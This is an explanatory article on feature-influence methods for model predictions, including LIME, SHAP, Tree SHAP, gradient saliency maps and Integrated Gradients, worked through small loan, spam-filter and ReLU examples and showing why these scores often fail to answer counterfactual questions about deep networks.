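# Feature-influence explanations of model predictions, and why they fall short for large neural networks

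## Influence scores and the simple models for which they are exact

A feature-influence explanation is a list of numbers, each showing how much one input contributed to a particular output of a machine-learning model. A model is a formula whose adjustable numbers a computer has set by working through past cases. Given facts about a new case, it returns a prediction, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan or that an X-ray shows pneumonia. The model's inputs, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word, are called features. The numbers in the explanation are influence scores, which research papers usually call attributions.

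Influence scores show which features mattered to a prediction and by how much, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe in their survey of the methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. People who ask for these scores usually want to know something more practical as well. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives two typical cases: a loan applicant asks whether a higher credit score would change the predicted risk of default, and a developer asks whether a model that reads X-rays reacts to a watermark on the image. Both questions concern the model's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would output if someone changed a feature. Influence scores answer such questions exactly for some simple models, but often fail to for deep neural networks, the large layered models that recognise images and generate text. Bilodeau and colleagues prove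 that two of the most popular tools, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing on these questions for such networks.

### A linear loan score

Suppose a bank scores its applicants with the formula

$$\text{score} = 1 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - 0.8 \times \text{debt}$$

where a higher score is better and both features are in tens of thousands of dollars. This is a linear model: it multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. An applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 1 scores 1 + 3.0 − 0.8 = 3.2.

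To explain the score of 3.2, the bank needs to compare the applicant with a reference input, called the baseline. It might pick a typical applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2, who scores 1.4. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, defends the need for a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the absence of the cause. The two applicants' scores differ by 1.8 points, which split as follows.

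| Feature | Baseline | Applicant | Change | Coefficient | Share of the 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 6 | +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Debt | 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Each share also correctly describes counterfactual behaviour. The score would drop by 1.0 if the applicant's income fell back to 4, whatever the debt, and by 0.8 if the debt rose back to 2, whatever the income.

The shares add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, a property called completeness. In symbols, for a model $f$, an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a score $\phi_j$ for each feature $j$,

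$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(x').$$

When the baseline is a set of inputs, the average prediction over the set replaces $f(x')$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. Without it, a score of 1.0 would have no units. Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a check that the scores leave nothing out, and they think it matters most when people use the model's output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium.

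The example also shows linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, in any model that sums separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Income's score of 1.0 comes from the term 0.5 × income, so the bank could rewrite the debt term without changing that score. Sundararajan and colleagues state the property more broadly. If one network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its influence scores should be the same weighted sum of their scores.

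The choice of baseline matters even in this small model. People who debug linear models commonly multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, which compares the applicant with someone who has no income and no debt. That baseline scores 1, and relative to it income gets 3.0 and debt gets −0.8. The applicant's debt now lowers her score, whereas under the earlier baseline it raised her score because it was lower than usual. Both splits are complete and correct, but they answer different comparisons. In a linear model, a reader can always work out what a further change would do, because dividing a feature's share by its distance from the baseline gives the same coefficient in either case. Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including all zeros, the population average, examples drawn from the training data and a blurred copy of an image.

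### Curves in place of straight lines

Few real relationships are linear. A generalized additive model, which statisticians have used since the 1990s, replaces each coefficient with a curve and still adds the results. Suppose the bank decides that income above 5 should not raise the score further. The income term then rises by 0.5 per unit up to 5 and stays at 2.5 beyond that. The applicant now scores 1 + 2.5 − 0.8 = 2.7, which is 1.3 above the baseline's 1.4. Income accounts for 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5 of that difference, and debt for 0.8.

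The split is still exact, because no term contains more than one feature. Moving income from 4 to 6 adds 0.5 at every level of debt, so the features' separate effects add up to the total change, whichever feature one changes first. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that in any additive model, a feature's SHAP score equals the height of its curve at the applicant's value, measured from the curve's average height. This holds even when the features are correlated, provided the method fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. Plotting a feature's scores for many applicants therefore recovers the model's curve for that feature. Bordt and von Luxburg tried this with an additive model trained on a public data set about travel, using the standard approximate SHAP software, and the points lay almost exactly on the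 feature's curve.

The share still doesn't show how a further change in income would affect the prediction. The applicant's income has a positive share of 0.5, yet a raise from 6 to 7 would not change the model's output, since she is already on the flat part of the curve. The share correctly describes the step from the baseline to her current income, but the effect of the next step can only be read from the whole curve. Bordt and von Luxburg observe more generally that SHAP scores do not depend on how the model behaves near the input, contrary to what many users believe.

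### What a deep network adds

A deep neural network is a chain of layers. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the features, much like the loan formula, then applies a simple non-linear step. The most common one, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The next layer does the same with these results. The non-linear steps make the network a patchwork of linear formulas, each valid in its own region of the input space, where otherwise it would reduce to a single linear formula. Bilodeau and colleagues cite results showing that ReLU networks of modest size can reproduce any such patchwork exactly.

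One ReLU is enough to spoil the tidy split. Take the score

$$\text{score} = 1 + \max(0,\ \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt}).$$

The baseline applicant (4, 2) scores 1, because 4 − 6 is negative, and the applicant at hand (6, 1) scores 4. Starting from the baseline, raising income alone to 6 adds nothing, lowering debt alone to 1 adds one point, and doing both adds three. Two of those three points appear only when both features change, so they can't be attributed to either feature alone. This is called an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

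Completeness still requires the two shares to add up to 3, so a tool has to divide the two joint points by some rule, and the result depends on the rule and on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show how much the baseline matters with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Compared with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature half the credit. Compared with (1, 0), it gives all of it to the second feature. They consider both answers correct, since choosing a different baseline means asking a different question. That is reasonable, but a user who sees only a score of one half cannot tell that the feature's effect depends entirely on the other feature.

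This problem is much larger for an image network. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which form nearly 50 million pairs, not counting larger groups. Each pixel also means very little on its own. Income means something to an applicant, and a bank can imagine changing it while holding debt fixed, but a dark pixel might belong to a tumour or to the background, and one can tell which only from the pixels around it. Similarly, the effect of the word "not" in a text depends on what follows it.

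### Faithful and plausible explanations

The coefficients of a linear model explain each prediction and also describe the model as a whole, since the same coefficients apply to every applicant. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) motivates the newer tools by arguing that a complex model cannot be summarised so briefly, but that its behaviour on one particular input may be simple enough to describe. That description covers only the one input. If a model uses different linear formulas for different ranges of inputs, the scores for one applicant may be no guide to another applicant whose prediction comes from a different formula.

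Linear models, additive models, short lists of rules and small decision trees are readable by design, because a person can inspect how they compute a prediction. Influence tools are mostly used on models that people can't read this way, and produce an explanation afterwards. Readable models lose less accuracy than one might expect, at least on tables with few features. Bordt and von Luxburg compared an additive model with three more complicated kinds on four data sets and found that it did fairly well, though on the harder data sets some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. Their comparison included a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar old ones. It had many interactions, but anyone can explain its output by showing the old cases, so a model with too many interactions for a list of scores to describe may still be explainable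 in another way.

An explanation produced after a prediction also may not be true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

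A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Anyone can check how the linear loan score is split among its features by redoing the sum, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by eye whether an explanation of a deep network is faithful, because someone who understood the network well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

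Jacovi and Goldberg extend the same suspicion to models that are supposedly readable by design. Many language networks use attention weights, numbers that set how strongly each word draws on the others. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several papers questioned this. But Jacovi and Goldberg also object to critics who dismiss a method after finding one counterexample. An explanation is shorter than the model it describes, so it must leave something out. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than declare it faithful or not.

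### Origins

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a gain that several players produce together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, restated it this way: let the players arrive in random order, and give each one the average amount that his arrival adds. If a pair of gloves is worth a dollar and an odd glove nothing, the owner of the only right glove, facing two owners of left gloves, gets about 67 cents and the others about 17 cents each. Applied to the one-ReLU loan score above, the same rule gives income 1 point and debt 2. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the rule to single predictions by treating features as players, and used random sampling to avoid a calculation that grows exponentially with the number of features. A year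 earlier, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) had proposed explaining a prediction by its gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to image networks to draw saliency maps, pictures that show each pixel's influence as a colour. LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, followed in 2016. Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), placed six existing methods in a single family and introduced SHAP, which brings Shapley's rule to that family. The same year, Sundararajan and colleagues published Integrated Gradients, whose formula matches one that Shapley and Robert Aumann had devised decades earlier and that economists use for dividing costs.

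## Tools that change the input: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all alter the input, run the model again and measure how the output changes. None of them needs access to the model's internals, so the same software can explain a decision tree, a neural network or a model on someone else's server. They differ in which altered inputs they try and how they turn the resulting outputs into scores.

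To see how these methods differ, suppose a toy spam filter gives an email a score of 50 if it contains both "free" and "prize", 10 if it contains only "free", 20 if it contains only "prize", and 0 if it contains neither.

### Hiding one feature at a time

Occlusion hides a single feature, reruns the model and takes the drop in output as that feature's score. Removing only "free" lowers the email's spam score from 50 to 20, so "free" gets 30. Removing only "prize" lowers it from 50 to 10, so "prize" gets 40. For a photograph, the usual procedure is to move a grey square across the image and record the drop at each position. The method takes little computation, since a model with 30 features needs only 31 runs.

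Each of these scores is a correct counterfactual, because it equals the change in output when that word is removed. But the scores add up to 70, while the prediction is 50, because 20 of the points appear only when both words are present, and occlusion counts them once for each word.

Occlusion makes the opposite error when features are redundant. If either word alone were enough for a spam score of 50, hiding one of them would change nothing, and both would get zero. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, reports this problem with a similar procedure that removes words one at a time. The procedure did badly at finding the words that small decision trees relied on, because removing a single word often left a tree's prediction unchanged.

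### How LIME works

For a text or an image, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many features at once, in random combinations, and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

1. It splits the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels. A list of ones and zeros records which parts are present.
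2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing. Missing words disappear and missing patches turn grey.
3. It runs the model on every copy.
4. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from the ones and zeros. The coefficients of this linear model are the influence scores.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$, out of a family $G$, that minimises

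$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the model under study, $z$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, and $z'$ is the copy's list of ones and zeros. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the model's outputs, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. The closeness weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues limit explanations to $K$ parts by setting $\Omega$ to infinity for any explanation with more. The Lasso, a standard statistical procedure, picks the $K$ parts, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients.

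In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, Google's Inception image network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME, limited to ten patches, highlighted the fretboard, and they took this as a sign that the mistake was reasonable. Explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes, while explaining a prediction by 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Almost all of the time is spent running the model.

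Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits of LIME. A list of patches cannot explain a network that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear formula that approximates it well there. LIME can at least measure how badly its linear model fits the altered copies, and the researchers suggest showing users that figure.

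### How the width of the neighbourhood changes the answer

The slope of the ReLU function, max(0, x), changes from 0 to 1 at x = 0. The point x = 0.1 is just above this change. If we fit a straight line to equally weighted samples drawn evenly from an interval centred on 0.1, the line's slope depends heavily on the size of the interval.

| Samples within | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 |
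| 1 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.51 |

The narrowest interval contains only the rising part, so the line matches the function exactly there. The widest contains almost equal stretches of the flat and rising parts, so its line has a slope near the average of the two parts' slopes. That line is also wrong about the prediction itself, giving about 2.55 at x = 0.1, where the function's value is 0.1. A user interested in the effect of a tiny change needs the slope of 1, and one interested in large changes may prefer the average, but neither slope shows that the function has a bend.

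LIME's scores for the spam filter shift in the same way. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the version of the email with both words missing has almost no weight, so LIME's coefficients approach occlusion's scores of 30 and 40. With equal weight on all four versions, the coefficients are 20 and 30.

Users therefore have to choose a width with little guidance. Teaching slides by SLDS LMU, a statistics group at the University of Munich, warn that the choice strongly affects the result and that there is no automatic way to make it. The group's online chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* adds that, without prior knowledge, any choice is arbitrary, and that it becomes harder to defend as the number of features grows. Porcari, Breschi and Formentin, in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, have since proposed an optimisation procedure that tunes the width. LIME's results also depend on chance, because it draws its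 altered copies at random. Another chapter from the Munich group, *LIME and Sampling*, compares two runs on the same function that differ only in the random seed.

### Shapley's rule applied to features

SHAP replaces LIME's adjustable weights with the rule that Shapley devised for dividing a joint gain. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features in total, forming the set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

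$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the amount that feature $i$ contributes when it is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

The spam filter's two words can be added in only two orders. "Free" adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, when it raises the output from 20 to 50. Its score is the average, 20. "Prize" adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is 30. The scores add up to 50, and each word gets half of the 20 points that require both words.

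In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee build on a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young to prove that no other way of assigning additive scores has all three of the following properties.

- Local accuracy: another name for completeness.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score does not fall.

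To illustrate consistency, suppose the developers raise the filter's output for both words from 50 to 60. "Free" now adds 10 or 40, depending on the order, and its score rises from 20 to 25. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any additive method that gives different scores must violate local accuracy or consistency. Occlusion violates local accuracy in the spam example, and LIME, with its usual weights, can violate either.

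The theorem applies only after someone defines $v(S)$. Removing the word "free" from an email is straightforward, but a loan model cannot run without a number for income. According to Sarpong and Commey, the definition of an absent feature is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods.

### Filling in absent features

SHAP usually fills in absent features with values from a background data set, typically a sample of past cases. For each background row, it keeps the present features at the applicant's values, copies the absent ones from that row, and runs the model. It then averages the outputs. The SHAP documentation describes this as simulating "missing", since most models cannot handle gaps in their input.

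The loan formula with one ReLU, 1 + max(0, income − 3 × debt), gives a score of 4 to the applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 1. In this example, the background consists of two people, one with an income of 4 and a debt of 2, and one with an income of 8 and a debt of 1.

| Values taken from the applicant | Output with first person's other values | Output with second person's other values | Average |
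|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Income | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Debt | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Shapley's rule then gives income −0.5 and debt 1, which add up to the difference between 4 and the average output of 3.5. Income had a score of 1 when the background contained only the first person. Adding one richer person makes income count against the applicant instead of for her, although neither she nor the model has changed.

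For a linear model, the calculation gives the same split as the bank's original table, with the background averages as the baseline. In other models, mixing one person's income with another's debt can produce combinations that no real applicant has, and researchers disagree about how to fill in correlated features.

### The cost of trying every subset

Each feature can be present or absent, so $d$ features form $2^d$ subsets. Ten features make 1,024 subsets, 20 make about a million and 30 make about a billion. The model must run once per background row for each subset. For an image of 10,000 pixels, the number of subsets has more than 3,000 digits, so nobody can compute the pixels' Shapley scores directly from the formula.

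One way out is to sample arrival orders at random, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did. Lundberg and Lee's alternative, Kernel SHAP, instead samples subsets and fits a linear model to the outputs, as LIME does. They proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley scores if the fit covers all subsets and gives each subset $S$ the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the linear model must match the baseline output and the prediction exactly. In the spam example, the two coefficients must therefore add up to 50, while staying as close as possible to the outputs for each word alone, which are 10 and 20. The best fit exceeds each output by 10, giving coefficients of 20 and 30, the same as Shapley's rule.

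Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. According to the documentation of Alibi, another explanation package, this is because removing a feature alone, or removing everything else, reveals the most about it. LIME gives high weight only to copies with little missing, so a nearly empty email gets far less weight than in Kernel SHAP.

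In practice the software tries a small fraction of the subsets. Kernel SHAP in RAPIDS, a set of tools for graphics processors, uses 2,048 samples plus two per feature by default. For 30 features that makes 2,108 out of about a billion subsets, but with 100 background rows, explaining one prediction still takes about 210,000 model runs. The *kernelshap* package for R computes exact scores by default for up to eight features, and beyond that mixes exact calculation with sampling. Lundberg and Lee tested the approach on two decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than sampling random arrival orders for similar accuracy, while LIME's scores could differ considerably from the Shapley scores. Because the sampled scores are estimates, a second run with different subsets can give somewhat different numbers.

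For images, the common remedy is to group pixels into patches and hide whole patches, as LIME does. Fifty patches have about a quadrillion subsets, but a few thousand samples cover them much better than they could cover the subsets of 10,000 separate pixels. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to score single pixels in images of handwritten digits only 28 pixels wide. Grouping makes the calculation feasible but loses detail. Each patch gets one score, so a small mark can't be distinguished from the rest of its patch, and different ways of dividing the image give different scores. Long texts raise the same computational problem for language models.

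### Exact scores for decision trees

A decision tree puts a case through a series of tests, such as whether income is above 5, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Widely used packages such as XGBoost and LightGBM build models that add up the outputs of many trees. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) presented Tree SHAP, which computes exact Shapley scores for these models without listing the subsets.

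The method relies on the fact that only the features tested on the way to a leaf decide whether a case reaches it. It can ignore all other features when scoring that leaf, however many columns the table has. The software can work out the scores leaf by leaf and add them up, first within a tree and then across trees, because a feature's Shapley score for a sum is the total of its scores for the parts.

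Suppose a small tree gives 20 to anyone with an income of 5 or less. Above that income, it gives 90 if debt is below 1.5 and 50 otherwise. The applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 1 gets 90, and the baseline applicant, with an income of 4 and a debt of 2, gets 20.

| Leaf | Output | Values of the applicant's that lead to it | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 5, debt below 1.5 | 90 | Income and debt | +45 | +45 |
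| Income above 5, debt 1.5 or more | 50 | Income only | +25 | −25 |
| Income 5 or less | 20 | Debt only, or neither | −20 | 0 |
| Total | | | 50 | 20 |

A case reaches the 90 leaf once both of the applicant's values have been added. Whichever value is added last is credited with 90, and each is last in half the orders, so each averages 45. The case passes through the 50 leaf only when income is added first. Income is then credited with 50 and debt with −50, so over all orders income averages +25 and debt −25. The case starts in the 20 leaf and always leaves it when income is added, so income is credited with −20. For longer paths, the software uses a short formula based on the number of features of each kind instead of going through the orders.

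The original version of Tree SHAP needs no background rows. Where a tree tests an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that took each one. As it moves down the tree, it tracks the share of feature subsets of each size that would reach each branch, so it can handle all subsets in one pass. The 2019 preprint *Explainable AI for Trees* gives a running time proportional to $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and a depth of at most $D$, against $TLM2^M$ for the direct method with $M$ features. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves, a depth of 6 and 30 features, that is roughly 2.3 million steps against two quadrillion.

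Tree SHAP suits tables of data in fields such as lending and medicine, where each column has a meaning and the best model is often a collection of trees. Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated the method on three medical data sets. The scores contain no sampling noise, so any difference between two patients' scores comes from the model and the data. The calculation is also fast enough for a developer to explain every row in a table and look for columns that matter more than they should. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome the model had to predict. A developer could spot this problem by seeing the ID number near the top of the list of scores. With another setting, Tree SHAP splits up the model's error instead of its output, which can help a developer find the columns that make its predictions worse.

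Tree SHAP can also report interactions separately, in a table with a row and a column for each feature. In the small loan tree, income alone has an effect of 30, debt alone has an effect of 0, and the remaining 40 points come from the pair. The ordinary scores of 50 and 20 don't show this split because each includes half of the 40. The table covers only pairs, so interactions among three or more features are still spread over its entries.

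### Exact scores and the user's question

Both versions of Tree SHAP compute their scores exactly, but they can give different scores for the same prediction because they define an absent feature differently. If the user supplies rows of background data (the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000), the current SHAP software uses the version that fills in absent features from those rows. Otherwise, it uses the version based on the counts of training cases in the tree.

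The unit of the scores can also mislead users. For an XGBoost model that sorts cases into two classes, the default scores add up to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other. A score of 1 can raise a probability from 12% to 27%, or from 88% to 95%. Users can get scores in probabilities only from the version with background data.

Even with the right unit and a sensible background, a Shapley score averages a feature's effect over many combinations, most of which the user didn't ask about. One of Lundberg and Lee's own examples shows the problem. A model gives a sickness score of 5 to a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 to a patient with both, and 0 to anyone else. For the patient with both, each symptom adds 5 if it is added first and subtracts 3 if it is added second, so each has a Shapley score of 1. When Lundberg and Lee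 asked 30 people to divide the credit between the symptoms, the most common answer matched SHAP much better than LIME. But a score of +1 would mislead a doctor who wants to know what happens to the sickness score if the cough goes away, because it would rise from 2 to 5. Occlusion answers this question correctly by giving the cough −3, but the two symptoms' occlusion scores add up to −6, while the model's output is 2.

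A Shapley score of zero can mislead in the same way. If the spam filter gave an email with both words a score of 10 instead of 50, "free" would add 10 when added first and subtract 10 when added second, so its Shapley score would be zero. Yet deleting "free" would raise the email's spam score from 10 to 20. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Even exact Shapley values cannot support that conclusion on their own. Finding out what a criterion does requires removing it and rerunning the analysis.

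## Tools that trace signals through the network

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP run the model on many altered inputs. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, hiding one pixel at a time takes 10,001 runs. Another family of tools uses the network's own formula to work back from the output through the layers, scoring every pixel in one pass. The user needs the network itself, including its weights, so these tools don't normally work on a model that runs on someone else's server. They are also useless for a decision tree, because its output is flat between thresholds and its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere.

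### The gradient as a score

A model's gradient at an input lists the output's slope with respect to each feature. For the loan score 1 + max(0, income − 3 × debt), the applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 1 has a gradient of 1 for income and −3 for debt. A small rise in her income raises the score by the same amount, and a small rise in her debt lowers it by three times as much. The baseline applicant, with an income of 4 and a debt of 2, is on the flat part of the formula, so both his slopes are zero.

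Software finds these slopes by backpropagation, which is also used to train networks. It follows the chain rule of calculus, multiplying the slopes of the steps along each route from a feature to the output and adding up the products. A ReLU unit lets the signal through unchanged if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient of an image network into a saliency map. They reasoned that, close to a given image, the score for a class such as "dog" is a roughly linear function of the pixel values, with the gradient supplying the coefficients. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels and plotted it as brightness. A small change to a bright pixel affects the class score a lot.

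The researchers expected bright pixels to lie on the object, so they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The maps clearly contained some information about location, even though the network had learned only from labels for whole images. But they often marked only part of an object, so a separate program had to extend the marked area to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

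Plotting choices also affect how a map looks. A few pixels usually have far larger slopes than the rest, and in *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn that a map can look almost entirely black unless the software caps these extremes. They also found that maps of photographs were clearer when they ignored the signs of the slopes. For example, the slopes are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, though both are evidence for "ball".

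### Saturation

A slope describes only tiny changes, so it can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Consider a network with one input and one ReLU,

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x).$$

In this example, the network has one input, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero even though x raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the input, but the result is still zero because 2 × 0 = 0.

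Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that occlusion can fail here too, as it did for the spam filter in which either word was enough. If x is the sum of two inputs that both equal 1, hiding either one leaves the output at 1.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slopes at many points between a baseline and the input. The score of feature $i$ is

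$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in output.

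For the loan applicant, the line runs from (4, 2) to (6, 1). The formula is flat for the first 40% of the line, and after that its slope is 1 for income and −3 for debt. Income gets 2 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.2 and debt gets −1 × 0.6 × −3 = 1.8. These add up to the difference of 3 between the two applicants' scores, but Shapley's rule gives income 1 and debt 2 for the same comparison.

Besides completeness and linearity, Sundararajan and colleagues list four properties that Integrated Gradients has.

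- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and have different predictions, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient lacks this property, as the saturation example shows.
- Dummy: a feature on which the output does not depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however their layers differ.
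- Symmetry: two interchangeable features with equal values, both in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores.

The appendix to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that scores do not depend on the units of measurement. Switching income from dollars to thousands of dollars and adjusting the model to match leaves the scores unchanged.

More than one method satisfies these properties. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path from baseline to input that preserves symmetry, but they acknowledge that Shapley's rule, which averages over many paths that each change one feature at a time, satisfies the same properties. The two methods can give different answers. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while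 Shapley's rule gives each input half. The researchers call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

The software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass. The researchers advise users to compare the total with the change in output and add steps if the two don't match. This is an easy way to check the arithmetic, but it doesn't test whether the scores answer the user's question.

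The scores have nonetheless helped researchers find a fault in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, and noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical scores. They traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine data on atoms with data on pairs of atoms. They also found that a network for classifying questions treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

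### The choice of baseline

Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the formula, a feature equal to its baseline value always scores zero, however steep its slopes are. The usual baseline for images is a black image, so black pixels always score zero. Gradient × input has the same problem when black is coded as 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, but whose map will never highlight the ball.

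Dark grey pixels lose most of their score in the same way, which is a problem when the evidence is dark, like the air around a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. With a white baseline, dark pixels could receive scores but white ones could not, so a white hospital mark that the network used as a shortcut would disappear from the map.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and whose prediction is near zero. A near-zero prediction is not enough, because someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and the influence scores would then partly reflect the microscope. Random noise and a black image both contain no object, but they note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Cleaner edges make the maps look more plausible but don't necessarily make them more faithful. For text they use a vector of zeros,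 which matches no actual word, and justify it by observing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference by asking what you want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over several shuffles. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one reference, but it makes it harder to say what each score is measured against.

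### Why depth makes the gradient noisy

Saliency maps of deep networks often look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. One possible cause is that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient can jump where two pieces meet. The number of these boundaries can grow exponentially with depth.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied the effect in networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer. They set the weights at random and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With a single hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, so the slope at one input barely helped predict the slope at the next.

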